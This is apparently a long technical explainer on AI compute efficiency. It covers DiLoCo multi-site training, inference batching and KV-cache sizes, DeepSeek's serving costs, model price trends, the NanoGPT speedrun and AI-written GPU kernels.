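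A single DiLoCo replica communicates no less than ordinary training, yet it also beat data parallelism, so the advantage must come from the outer momentum, which the ordinary runs lacked. At 10 billion parameters, two replicas had no higher loss than a single replica, and four raised it by about 0.5%. The trend with model size may also be less steady than it appears. With four replicas, the excess loss over data parallelism rose from 0.18% at 4 billion parameters to 0.29% at 10 billion, although Charles and colleagues predicted the learning rates and batch sizes for these two models instead of tuning them.

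DiLoCo also works well with larger batches. For a model with 10 billion parameters, the study's formulas give a best batch size for two replicas that is about three times the best size for data parallelism. Larger batches give developers another way around the limits that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph described, which depend strongly on batch size.

For models larger than they could train, Charles and colleagues simulated only the communication. Training a model like DeepSeek-V3, at 20 seconds per step, would require links of 324 Gbit/s between sites to spend half the time computing with data parallelism, but only 4.3 Gbit/s with DiLoCo and 100 inner steps. Spending 95% of the time computing would require 687 Gbit/s with data parallelism or 72 Gbit/s with DiLoCo. The simulation cannot measure the quality of the trained model.

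### Waiting for the slowest site

In the original DiLoCo, all replicas had to take part in every exchange, so one slow or broken site could hold up the others. Douillard, Rush and colleagues removed this requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). A central program on ordinary processors collects updates from whichever replicas are ready, gives more weight to those that have processed more text, and sends back new parameters. A replica that drops out can rejoin later.

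In a simulated cluster of 1.2 million chips, each chip failed about once a year, so one failed every 26 seconds on average. With eight replicas, the cluster spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for data parallelism that can continue with fewer chips after a failure. A model with 5 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens under these conditions, averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.6 on image tests, compared with 69.7 and 59.4 for the data-parallel version.

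The central program still has to wait a little for the replicas. In a test with two generations of Google's chips, waiting for all eight replicas left the chips idle 16% of the time. Continuing as soon as one replica was ready removed the idle time but lowered the average score on image tests from 37.6 to 25.7. Waiting slightly longer, within the spare time in the exchange, raised the score to 37.0 without leaving any chips idle.

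*Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, a 2026 paper, replaces the exact average with an approximate one, so that delays and lost connections do less harm. On models of up to a billion parameters, training progress was close to DiLoCo's, and the chips spent much more of their time computing.

### Runs across distant sites

Companies with fast private networks carried out the largest known multi-site training runs, using ordinary data parallelism. According to Epoch AI, Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data-centre buildings, and in 2025 NVIDIA tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

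Training runs over slower links have been much smaller. In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) reported using Decoupled DiLoCo to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2–5 Gbit/s. Sending the model's gradients once as 16-bit numbers would take 38 seconds at 5 Gbit/s, so exchanging them after every step would have been impractical.

Several start-ups even train over the public internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the largest completed runs at 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest models. One of them, Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, had 10 billion parameters and used DiLoCo with 100 inner steps and 8-bit exchanges. Its sites trained for about 38 minutes at a time, then exchanged data for 7 minutes. At the end of 2025, Covenant AI was still training a 72-billion-parameter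 model in this way.

Epoch AI considers much larger runs over the internet technically feasible, but less efficient than centralised ones. It estimates that going from one replica to eight is equivalent to dividing the training compute by 1.5. If that trend continued, a run with 10,000 replicas would need six times the FLOP of a centralised run. This estimate is very uncertain because no one has tested DiLoCo with close to that many replicas.

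The supply of chips is a bigger obstacle to training over the internet than the links are. Covenant AI's network, the largest that Epoch AI found, delivered about 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, around 1/300 of what a leading data centre delivers. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which would be enough for a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Compute for internet training has grown about twentyfold per year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest training runs overall, but Epoch AI does not expect internet training to catch up this decade.

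## Serving models: memory bandwidth, batching and price

Running a trained model to answer users' requests is called serving, or inference, and a popular model is served for months or years. Serving needs only the forward pass, so it takes a third of the FLOP per token that training does, but the arithmetic units can still spend most of their time waiting for memory.

### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

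Serving has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once and stores the prompt's keys and values in the KV cache. In decoding, the model writes the answer one token at a time. At each step, it reads the parameters and the cache, then adds the new token's keys and values to the cache.

Eight H100s serving Llama 3.1 405B with 8-bit parameters can together read all 405 GB of parameters in 15 milliseconds. This example ignores attention and communication. Processing a prompt of 5,000 tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or 256 milliseconds at the FP8 peak, so compute limits prefill. Generating 5,000 tokens for a single user takes the same number of FLOP, but the chips must read the parameters once per token. Those reads take 76 seconds, and the Tensor Cores are busy for about 0.3% of that time.

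### Batching and the memory it needs

The main remedy is to generate answers for many users in one batch, but each conversation needs memory for its own cache. Llama's cache takes 516 KB per token, or 2.6 GB for a conversation of 5,000 tokens. The eight H100s have 235 GB left after storing the parameters, enough for 91 such conversations. Reading the parameters and all 91 caches takes 24 milliseconds per step, which lowers each user's speed from about 66 to 42 tokens per second but raises total output from about 66 to 3,800.

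MoE models need much larger batches. Each of DeepSeek-V3's 256 experts receives only one token in 32 on average, so a batch must contain about 9,600 tokens before each expert gets the 300 needed to keep an H100's Tensor Cores busy. Providers therefore spread the experts over many servers and pool requests from all the servers' users. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) points out that adding servers to such a group raises the output of each server as well as the total.

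Larger batches slow down each user's answers. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, ran DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, on a system of 384 Huawei chips. With a limit of 50 milliseconds per token, each chip produced 1,943 tokens per second, which means it was serving up to 97 users at once. With a limit of 15 milliseconds, output fell to 538 tokens per second and the number of users to about eight. The trade-off gets steeper at high speeds. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T*, a benchmark of coding agents on NVIDIA's GB200 racks, doubling each user's speed from 100 to 200 tokens per second raised the cost per million tokens from $0.008 to $0.17. A price per token therefore means little unless the speed is also given.

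How many conversations fit also depends on how the software allocates memory. Early serving programs reserved one unbroken block of memory for each request, large enough for the longest answer allowed. If the limit was 2,048 tokens and the conversation ended after 500, about three quarters of the block went unused. In 2023, Kwon and colleagues at Berkeley found that such programs filled only 20–38% of their cache memory with useful data.

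Their method, PagedAttention, divides the memory into small blocks, for example of 16 tokens each, and assigns a new block only when a conversation needs one. A table records where each conversation's blocks are, and the attention kernel looks them up. At most one block per conversation is partly empty, and requests that begin with the same text can share blocks. The group's program, vLLM, handled two to four times as many requests as the best systems of the time without slowing responses. That was a one-time gain, since rival programs now use paging too. vLLM has become the default open-source choice, according to Desigeek's *LLM Inference Stack Part 3 Serving at Scale* (2026).

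### Smaller caches

Developers can also design models that store less. In the original form of attention, every head stores its own key and value for each token. Llama 3.1 405B has 128 heads, but groups of 16 share one key and one value, so only eight pairs remain. With 126 layers, 128 entries per vector and two bytes per entry, this gives

126 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 bytes = 516,096 bytes per token.

DeepSeek-V3 stores a single compressed vector per layer, from which all heads derive their keys and values. Training adjusts the compression matrix along with the rest of the model. Zhao and colleagues give the resulting sizes for 16-bit numbers.

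| Model | Cache per token | Cache for 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 KB | 0.35 GB |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 328 KB | 1.6 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 516 KB | 2.6 GB |

If Llama's cache were as small as DeepSeek-V3's, the 235 GB in the example would hold about 670 conversations instead of 91, and arithmetic would become the bottleneck.

Even at 70 KB per token, the cache for a million-token text would fill 70 GB, almost all of an H100's memory, for one user. DeepSeek-V4 shrinks the cache by merging the entries of neighbouring tokens. Some layers combine every 128 tokens into one entry, which leaves about 7,800 entries for a million tokens, and each new token uses all of them. Other layers combine every four tokens, and each new token uses only the 512 entries that a fast preliminary scoring step ranks highest. All layers also keep the last 128 tokens uncompressed, because recent text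 usually matters most.

*DeepSeek-V4* reports that, with a context of a million tokens, the larger V4 model needs 10% of the cache and 27% of the FLOP per token of its predecessor, V3.2. Its cache is about 2% of what a model that shared keys and values the way Llama does would need. V4's attention therefore reduces both operations and memory traffic, whereas paging only makes room for larger batches.

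Independent tests by the group behind the open-source serving program SGLang support the design. LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* reports that generation slowed by less than 10% when the text grew from 4,000 to 900,000 tokens. Most compressed entries go unused at any one step, so SGLang can also move them to the server's ordinary memory, which raised throughput up to threefold on prompts of 200,000 tokens.

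### Separate machines, drafts and fewer bits

When the same GPUs handle both prefill and decoding, a long prompt can delay answers already being generated. Many providers therefore run the two phases on separate groups of servers, choosing the batch size and how to split the model across GPUs for each. The prefill servers must then send the cache to the decoding servers. Over a 50 GB/s link, this takes about 7 milliseconds per 5,000 tokens for DeepSeek-V3 and 52 milliseconds for Llama 405B, whose cache is larger.

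Speculative decoding uses the Tensor Cores' idle time during decoding. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, as if they were part of a prompt. The large model keeps the drafted tokens that come before the first one it rejects and replaces that one, so with a suitable acceptance rule the quality of the text does not change. DeepSeek-V3 comes with a one-layer module for drafting. Zhao and colleagues report that when the module drafts one additional token, the large model accepts it 80–90% of the time, which would give 1.8 to 1.9 tokens per pass. They measured a speedup of 1.8 times.

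Checking drafts takes additional FLOP, and those used on rejected tokens are wasted. The method therefore helps only while the Tensor Cores have time to spare. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports that in tests of DeepSeek-V4 on AMD chips, it helped a great deal with small batches but reduced throughput with large ones.

Storing parameters in fewer bits reduces the time needed to read the model from memory and leaves more room for caches. DeepSeek-V4 stores its experts in FP4. Current chips multiply FP4 parameters by FP8 vectors no faster than they multiply two FP8 numbers, so for now the gain comes entirely from storing and moving less data. Models can remain accurate when compressed this way. Zuo and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 with 8-bit integers and got results comparable to DeepSeek's own service on 16 tests.

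### A speed limit from the network

Spreading experts over many GPUs relieves the memory but puts the network in the path of every token. Zhao and colleagues calculated how fast DeepSeek-V3 could write if nothing but the network held it back. They assume one expert per GPU and 32 tokens at a time. Each token's vector has about 7,000 entries and goes to nine experts, at 3 bytes per entry in total (FP8 out, BF16 back). Over InfiniBand, the round trip takes

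3 bytes × 32 × 9 × 7,000 / 50 GB/s = 120.96 microseconds.

The system alternates between two micro-batches, as in training, so each layer takes two round trips, or 241.92 microseconds, and 61 layers take 14.76 milliseconds. This limits each user to about 67 tokens per second. With a link of 900 GB/s, as in NVIDIA's GB200 racks, the round trip falls to 6.72 microseconds and the limit rises to about 1,200 tokens per second.

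Both numbers are theoretical. They are based on one token per step, so speculative decoding could raise them, but they also require that the links are fully used and that computation never takes longer than the transfers. The second is especially optimistic because a GB200 rack has 72 GPUs, so each would have to hold three or four of the 256 experts. Reading those experts' weights from memory at 8 TB/s takes around 20 microseconds per layer, three times as long as the transfer.

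But faster links make a large practical difference. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* compares GB200 racks with H100 servers. At 54 tokens per second per user, a million tokens cost $0.082 on the GB200 and $0.59 on the H100. At 100 tokens per second, they cost $0.11 on the GB200 and $2.18 on the H100, about 20 times as much, although an hour on a GB200 chip costs only 1.6 times as much as an hour on an H100.

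### DeepSeek's accounts for one day

DeepSeek published operating figures for its V3 and R1 models for 24 hours in late February 2025. They cover its website, its app and paid access for developers. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces most of them:

- Users sent 608 billion input tokens. For 342 billion of these, or 56%, the system found the keys and values already stored on disk from earlier requests and did not have to compute them again.
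- The models wrote 168 billion tokens, at 20–22 tokens per second for each user.
- A server with eight H800s processed about 73,700 input tokens per second, including those found on disk, or wrote about 14,800.

The trade publication The Decoder reports that the service used 226.75 servers on average. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, this comes to $87,072 for the day. At the stated rates, the input would occupy 95 servers and the output 131, which together almost exactly match the reported total. This split implies a cost of $0.06 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens. Writing a token therefore cost five times as much as reading one, even though both require the same arithmetic with the model's parameters.

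DeepSeek put its theoretical revenue at $562,027, which would give a profit of 545% of cost, or about 85% of revenue. This assumes that every token was billed at R1's price. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* lists R1's input prices as $0.14 per million tokens found on disk and $0.55 per million for the rest. At those prices, input tokens would bring in $194,000, so the remaining $368,000 implies a price of about $2.19 per million output tokens.

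Actual revenue was much lower. As the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi (2025) explains, V3 was cheaper than R1, the website and app were free, and DeepSeek gave discounts at night. The costs also include only GPU rent. The 545% figure therefore doesn't measure the company's profit, but it does show that R1's price was several times the cost of the hardware. DeepSeek would have covered its GPU costs with about 15% of the theoretical revenue.

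Outsiders have come close to DeepSeek's efficiency using SGLang, which is open software. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism on 96 H100 GPUs* (2025) reports 52,300 input and 22,300 output tokens per second per server. That output speed is higher than DeepSeek's, but it doesn't show that SGLang was more efficient, because the test prompts had 2,000 tokens while DeepSeek's users had an average of 4,989 tokens in the cache. LMSYS gives a cost of $0.20 per million output tokens, a fifth of DeepSeek's price for developers at the time. This equals $16 an hour for an eight-GPU server that only generates output, so it appears to leave out the cost of processing prompts.

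### What software adds on the same chips

Benchmarks that test the same chip repeatedly show how much serving software improves after a chip or model comes out. NVIDIA compares its GB300 results from two rounds, six months apart, of the industry benchmark MLPerf. Shan and colleagues tracked DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the B200 for the six weeks after its release, using InferenceX, an open benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis. In the table, "online" means requests arrive over time and the system has to meet limits on response time. "Offline" means the system can process requests in any order.

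| Chip and model | Period | Increase in throughput |
|---|---|---|
| GB300, DeepSeek-R1, online | 6 months | 2.77 times |
| GB300, DeepSeek-R1, offline | 6 months | 1.68 times |
| GB300, Llama 3.1 405B, online | 6 months | 1.52 times |
| GB300, Llama 3.1 405B, offline | 6 months | 1.21 times |
| B200, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 50 tokens/s per user | 6 weeks | about 1.7 times |

NVIDIA attributes the gains for DeepSeek-R1 to using fewer, faster kernels and dividing attention work more evenly among GPUs. The Decoder notes that MLPerf results from different chipmakers are only partly comparable. That matters less when comparing results for one company's chip at two dates.

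Llama, an older and simpler model, gained least, probably because engineers had been tuning its software for longer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro on AMD's MI355X gained most, from the worst starting point. It ran at one or two tokens per second per user when the model came out, and within a month AMD's engineers had raised throughput more than a hundredfold. Nearly all of that gain came from replacing slow stand-in code with proper kernels and getting FP4 to work. Such gains recur with each new chip and model. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs* reports that serving the newer DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on a B300 became 56% cheaper after the first result on 2 October 2026. But much of this work only closes the gap between what a chip could do and what the first version of its software achieves.

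By June 2026, serving DeepSeek-V4-Pro on GB300 racks cost $0.156 per million output tokens at 50 tokens per second per user. That is about half DeepSeek's cost in early 2025, for a larger model at more than twice the speed. However, the two estimates use different prices for GPU time.

### How fast prices fall, and why

In *The Price of Progress* (2026, first version 2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues give the most careful estimate of price trends. They measured the cost of running a whole benchmark, since a model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it writes long chains of reasoning. For each model, they multiplied the number of tokens it used by the lowest market price, taken from archived price lists from April 2024 to November 2025. The largest sample, for the science test GPQA-Diamond, has 138 prices for 93 models.

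They then estimated how the logarithm of this cost changes over time for a given score. The main analysis keeps only models on the price frontier, leaving out any that were both worse and more expensive than an earlier model.

Two adjustments are meant to isolate technical progress. The first is to look only at open-weight models. Anyone can run these, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the GPUs, and looking only at them removes most of the effect of shrinking profit margins. The second removes the effect of cheaper hardware. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year, and multiply each rate by 0.7. In the table, 2 means the cost halves every year, and a number below 1 means it rises.

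| Test and models | Yearly fall in cost | After hardware adjustment | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond, frontier | 5.3 times | 3.7 times | 1.7–8.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond, frontier, open-weight | 4.6 times | 3.2 times | 1.5–6.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond, all open-weight | 1.2 times | 0.85 times | 0.4–1.7 |
| AIME (mathematics), frontier | 11.7 times | 8.2 times | 3.7–18.1 |
| AIME, frontier, open-weight | 4.7 times | 3.3 times | 1.4–7.9 |
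| AIME, all open-weight | 2.7 times | 1.9 times | 1.0–3.6 |

The headline estimate of about three times per year comes from the second and fifth rows and depends heavily on the choice of models. Following the frontier is sensible because buyers tend to pick the cheapest model that is good enough, but it also excludes later models that brought no improvement, which builds some of the decline into the sample. Across all open-weight models, there was no clear decline on GPQA-Diamond after the hardware adjustment.

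The exact size of the hardware adjustment matters less. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that AI chips have delivered 49% more performance per dollar each year since 2023, which would make the estimate 3.1 times for both tests. The bigger problem is that performance per dollar may be the wrong measure for serving. The GB200 rack's cost per token was seven to twenty times lower than the H100's, a far larger gain than two or three years of 49% growth would give. If providers moved to such systems during the period, some of the progress attributed to algorithms came from faster links and memory.

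The data also don't account for response speed. In a discussion of the first version, *How Fast Is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference*, a reader objected that prices depend on how quickly a provider answers. According to the reply, many prices do still reflect a preference for fast answers, but taking the cheapest provider for each model hopefully reduces the problem.

### Better software or smaller models

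The threefold gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithmic progress includes serving software, MoE designs, better training data and distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a stronger model's outputs. They do not separate these contributions, but their data suggest that improvements to the models matter more than improvements to the software.

Costs fell 31-fold per year in the highest group of scores on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest. Better serving software should make weak and strong models cheaper at similar rates, whereas small models catching up with recent large ones would produce this pattern. Gundlach and colleagues also found only one proprietary model whose price changed after release, so users of these models got lower prices almost entirely through new models. Providers may have kept some of the savings from software in the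 meantime.

Researchers disagree about whether distillation should count as efficiency. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of 3.22 times per year as a measure of algorithmic efficiency. It attributes the faster fall in raw prices, which an earlier Epoch AI study put at 9 to 900 times per year, partly to distillation and overtraining. Overtraining means training a small model on far more text than the cheapest training run for the same ability would use. But the 3.22 estimate still includes both effects, because Gundlach and colleagues corrected only for hardware and competition.

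The distinction doesn't matter to a company deciding whether it can afford to use a model, but it does matter to anyone estimating the total compute behind an ability, because both methods move some of the compute from serving to training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold in this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. A distilled model also depends on the compute used to train its teacher. DeepSeek, for instance, trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding before distilling them into V4.

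Although prices have fallen, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running frontier models on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, because the models grew larger and reasoned at greater length. On GPQA-Diamond, scores at a fixed cost improved only about half as fast as scores overall.

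## The NanoGPT speedrun: fewer operations or faster ones

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model in the shortest time on one server with eight H100s. Because the hardware, the text and the target stay fixed, the results show fairly clearly how much of a speedup comes from doing fewer operations and how much comes from running them faster. Serving prices don't allow that separation.

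Under the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), the model has to reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed sample of web text. Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so 3.28 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−3.28), or about 1 in 27. Contestants have to submit enough runs to show that the average loss meets the target. They can't change the training or test text, but they can change nearly everything else, as long as the model uses no more than about 124 million parameters per token, roughly what the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 used in 2019.

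Servers differ slightly in speed, so each new official time is the previous record minus the improvement measured on a single server. In an example from METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, the record stood at 86.10 seconds. A contestant's server took 86.74 seconds with the same code and 86.22 with an improved version, so the official time fell by 0.52 seconds, to 85.58.

### From 45 minutes to 6.7 seconds

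The first entry, from May 2024, is a reproduction of GPT-2 by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, which took 45 minutes and 10 billion tokens. By early 2025, the record had fallen to 3 minutes and 0.73 billion tokens. METR counted 77 records by March 2026, the last at 1.43 minutes. The table shows some of the changes.

| Change | Time before | Time after | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon, a new optimiser | 31.4 min | 24.9 min | Fewer operations |
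| Dividing Muon's extra work among the GPUs | 15.2 min | 13.1 min | Faster operations |
| New version of PyTorch | 13.1 min | 12.0 min | Faster operations |
| Activations in BF16 | 8.2 min | 7.8 min | Faster operations |
| Fused kernel for part of each layer | 109.2 s | 106.9 s | Faster operations |
| Lookup table for pairs of tokens | 104.9 s | 99.3 s | Fewer operations |

Muon changes how training turns gradients into parameter updates. The gradient for a weight matrix is a matrix that can be written as USVᵀ, where U and V describe directions and S sets how strongly the update acts along each. Muon replaces it with roughly UVᵀ, so that the update acts about equally in every direction instead of mostly in a few. Computing this exactly would be too slow, so Muon approximates it with five rounds of matrix products. Jordan estimates that models learn about 1.5 times as much per token with Muon,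 for less than 2% more time. Much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, have since been trained with it.

The lookup table stores a vector for each pair of neighbouring tokens (some pairs share one), and the model adds this vector to its own. Finding an entry takes almost no arithmetic, and with the table the model needs less training to reach the target.

Later contestants took this idea much further. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists a record that cut the time from 67.56 to 39.9 seconds with several changes at once, including a table of 84.6 million rows, more FP8 arithmetic and a way to launch all the kernels of a training step together. On 28 October 2026, Brunborg lowered the record to 6.7 seconds by using the server's CPUs, which had been mostly idle. The CPUs build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of text. The model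 receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them.

Eight H100s running at full speed in FP8 can do at most about 1.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 6.7 seconds. The first entry needed about 7.4 × 10¹⁸, counting 6 FLOP per parameter per token. So at least a factor of 70 in the total speedup of about 400 times must come from doing fewer operations on the GPUs. But this record is weak evidence that neural networks now learn faster, because the model gets part of the answer from a table covering far more text than it could train on in that time.

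### A factor of about 1.1

Before these latest records were set, Hans Gundlach measured the two kinds of gain in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026). He asked two AI systems, Claude and Codex, to estimate how many tokens and FLOP each record used, then compared the fall in FLOP with the fall in time. Training had become roughly 30 times faster. A factor of about 28 came from needing fewer operations, and only about 1.1 from using the hardware better.

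The contest's published figures provide a rough check that doesn't rely on an AI system's estimates. Between the first entry and early 2025, training time fell 15-fold and the number of tokens fell 13.7-fold, so tokens per second rose by a factor of 1.1. Leaving out attention, if each token took about the same number of FLOP throughout, utilisation rose from about 35% to 38% of the BF16 peak.

Part of the explanation is that the starting point, Karpathy's 2024 software, already had fused kernels, FlashAttention and automatic compilation. If 85% of peak is the realistic limit, a team starting at 35% utilisation could gain at most a factor of 2.4 without changing the number format. A contest that started from 2019 software would have left far more room for faster kernels.

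The 1.1 is also a net figure. The first three changes marked "faster operations" in the table multiply to a factor of 1.33, so other changes must have made the GPUs less efficient. One record from May 2026 shows how this happens.

In attention, part of each token's output repeats information from the token's own value vector. The new method subtracts some of that part, and the model learns how much to subtract in each head. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) reports tests on a server with eight H200s, where the previous record's code took 80.40 seconds. Cutting 30 training steps saved 1.64 seconds, but the loss missed the target. Adding the new method let the model meet the target with fewer steps, but each step took longer, and the run took 79.85 seconds. The extra work per step used up about two thirds of the time saved by the shorter schedule. A later record saved 0.3 seconds by computing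 the same subtraction more efficiently. On a graph of tokens per second, the two records together would look like a slight decline, although the second came entirely from better use of the hardware.

The 1.1 is therefore a net figure. Engineering slightly more than made up for the speed lost to new model designs, so its own contribution was more than 10%.

The estimate is also too rough to distinguish 1.1 from 1.0 or 1.3. Because it is a ratio, an error of 20% in the FLOP for the latest records would shift it by about 20%. Differences between servers also matter at this scale, since in djdumpling's tests a rented H100 server took 85.9 seconds to run code with an official time of about 82. In a second track of the contest, for models with about 350 million parameters, Gundlach found a larger gap between the fall in FLOP and the fall in time, though fewer operations still explained most of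 the speedup.

Gundlach also asked Claude to give each record a single label, such as "architecture" or "optimizer", and found that architecture contributed most. These labels don't affect the 1.1 figure, but even after spot checks they are less reliable than they look, because one record can combine several kinds of change. A January 2025 record, for example, combined FP8 arithmetic in the output layer with a new learning-rate schedule.

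Human labels have similar problems. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a contestant's account of 16 changes in 2025, attributes about 19 seconds of savings to machine learning and 9 to engineering. Yet one "engineering" change halves the FLOP for multiplying a matrix by its own transpose, since half the result mirrors the other half, while a "machine learning" change updates certain parameters only every second step, so the GPUs exchange those gradients half as often.

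### GPT-2 in 2019 and 2024

Gundlach compared two training runs for GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, to see what happened before the contest began. OpenAI's run in 2019 cost an estimated $43,000 to $50,000. In 2024, Karpathy spent $672 to match its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short texts.

Part of the 74-fold difference comes from cheaper hardware. Google's TPU v3, the device OpenAI is thought to have used, delivered 420 TFLOP/s for $8 an hour. Gundlach puts the H100 at 1,979 TFLOP/s for $3.44, which makes each FLOP about 11 times cheaper. Karpathy also needed about a third of the FLOP, because he trained on better text and OpenAI probably repeated its text many times. This leaves

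$50,000 / 11 / 3 / $672 = 2.25

for hardware-use gains over five years. (With hardware prices rounded to a factor of 10, it would be 2.5.)

The result depends heavily on the inputs. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many times the 2019 run went through its training text. Gundlach assumes 10 passes, or about 100 billion tokens. Epoch AI's database, which the post quotes, lists 12 as the most credible number but gives an average estimate of about 20.

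The hardware factor also needs correcting, to about 5.5, because Karpathy's software used BF16 on dense matrices, for which the H100's peak is only half of 1,979 TFLOP/s.

| Cost in 2019 | Hardware factor | Passes through the text | FLOP saving | Remaining factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 11 | 10 | 3 | 2.25 |
| $43,000 | 11 | 10 | 3 | 1.9 |
| $43,000 | 11 | 20 | 6 | 1.0 |
| $43,000 | 5.5 | 10 | 3 | 3.9 |
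| $43,000 | 5.5 | 20 | 6 | 1.9 |

Gundlach rejects 20 passes partly because that number would leave a factor below 1, meaning that software had become worse at using the hardware. With the BF16 peak, that objection no longer applies, and a factor between 2 and 4 looks more plausible than 1.

The same inputs also give each run's utilisation. According to documentation on Mintlify for a related leaderboard, OpenAI used 32 TPU v3 units for 168 hours. The run used 11% of their peak if it covered 100 billion tokens and 22% if it covered 200 billion. Karpathy's run covered about 30 billion tokens in roughly 195 GPU-hours, or 39% of the BF16 peak. These figures are all possible, so utilisation alone can't show how often OpenAI repeated its text.

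Another estimate is far higher. According to METR, Parker Whitfill calculated that training a model like GPT-2 has become 707 times faster on fixed hardware since 2019. Both Whitfill and Gundlach find that the FLOP needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 per year. Over seven years, that compounds to a factor of 27 to 41, so faster operations would account for the remaining factor of 17 to 26.

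Most of the disagreement probably comes from number formats. Whitfill counts the move to BF16 as a gain on fixed hardware, whereas Gundlach's hardware factor is based on chips' low-precision peaks, which leaves that gain out of the remainder. An H100's BF16 peak is about 15 times its peak for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so this choice could account for nearly all of the gap. Both numbers are valid as long as anyone using Whitfill's does not also count the move to BF16 as hardware growth.

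### What a single server leaves out

The speedrun rewards some changes that would hardly matter in a long run, and penalises some that might help. djdumpling tried training on shorter texts first, which should have saved about 3 seconds. But each change of length made the software recompile its kernels during the timed run, which took longer than the shorter texts saved. In a run of several weeks, the delay would be negligible. Contestants have also tuned the end of training closely to the target loss of 3.28, but the maintainer would reject an AI agent's proposal to freeze part of the model once the loss comes within about 0.001 of the target.

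Jordan accepts that some of the methods probably won't work at larger scale, but reports one encouraging test. The contest code from 18 October 2024, scaled up to 1.5 billion parameters, matched GPT-2 XL on HellaSwag for $233. Karpathy's run cost 2.5 times as much, $576, by the same accounting, which apparently assumes a lower GPU price than the $672 figure. On the small model, the same code was 3.4 to 3.8 times as fast as the first entry, so a good part of the gain remained when the model was twelve times larger. Frontier models are hundreds of times larger again, and the test provides little evidence about them.

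The speedrun's biggest omission is communication. A model with 124 million parameters fits easily on each GPU, so contestants don't need pipeline or tensor parallelism, and no data has to travel between servers. The GPUs exchange gradients, but sending 124 million of them once over NVLink in BF16 takes about 0.6 milliseconds, in a training step of about 55 milliseconds. Three records in 2025 improved this exchange, partly by overlapping it with computation, and together shortened the run by 1.5%. In DeepSeek-V3, overlapping communication with computation probably made training 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. A contest on one server can't measure gains of that kind, so the 1.1 figure is weak evidence of the value of systems work in large clusters.

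Gundlach argues that companies invest so much in such work mainly because it makes larger models possible, by easing the limits set by memory and data movement, rather than because it makes a given model cheaper. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that such work is hard to see from outside. If a company's utilisation stays the same while its models grow, an observer would credit all the progress to additional compute.

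This fits what Meta and DeepSeek reported, but the same efficiency gain can often be described as making a training run possible or as making it cheaper. If DeepSeek had not overlapped communication with computation, it would have had to pay for more GPU-hours or, with a fixed number of chips and a deadline, train a smaller model or use less text.

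## GPU kernels written by AI

Engineers have to rewrite kernels for each new generation of chips, and AI models now do part of this work. Google and Meta run AI-written kernel code in production, and some of it has shortened the training of Google's models. This could create a feedback loop in which better kernels free up compute, the compute is used to train better AI, and the better AI writes better kernels.

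### A task that a program can grade

Kernels suit automated search because a program can measure both correctness and speed, as *Kernel-Smith* (2026) points out. Compiling a kernel takes seconds or minutes and running it usually takes milliseconds, so a system can test many versions a day. Testing a new optimiser or model design means training a model, which takes far more time and compute.

Most systems use some version of the following loop:

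1. A language model receives a slow but trusted reference program, along with earlier attempts and their scores, and writes a new kernel.
2. A compiler translates the kernel. If this fails, the error message goes back to the model.
3. The kernel runs on test inputs, and a program checks that its outputs match the reference's within a tolerance.
4. If they match, the program times the kernel over repeated runs.
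5. The kernel goes into an archive, from which the system picks examples for the next attempt.

*Kernel-Smith* picks some of the fastest kernels and some that differ from them, so that the search doesn't get stuck on one design.

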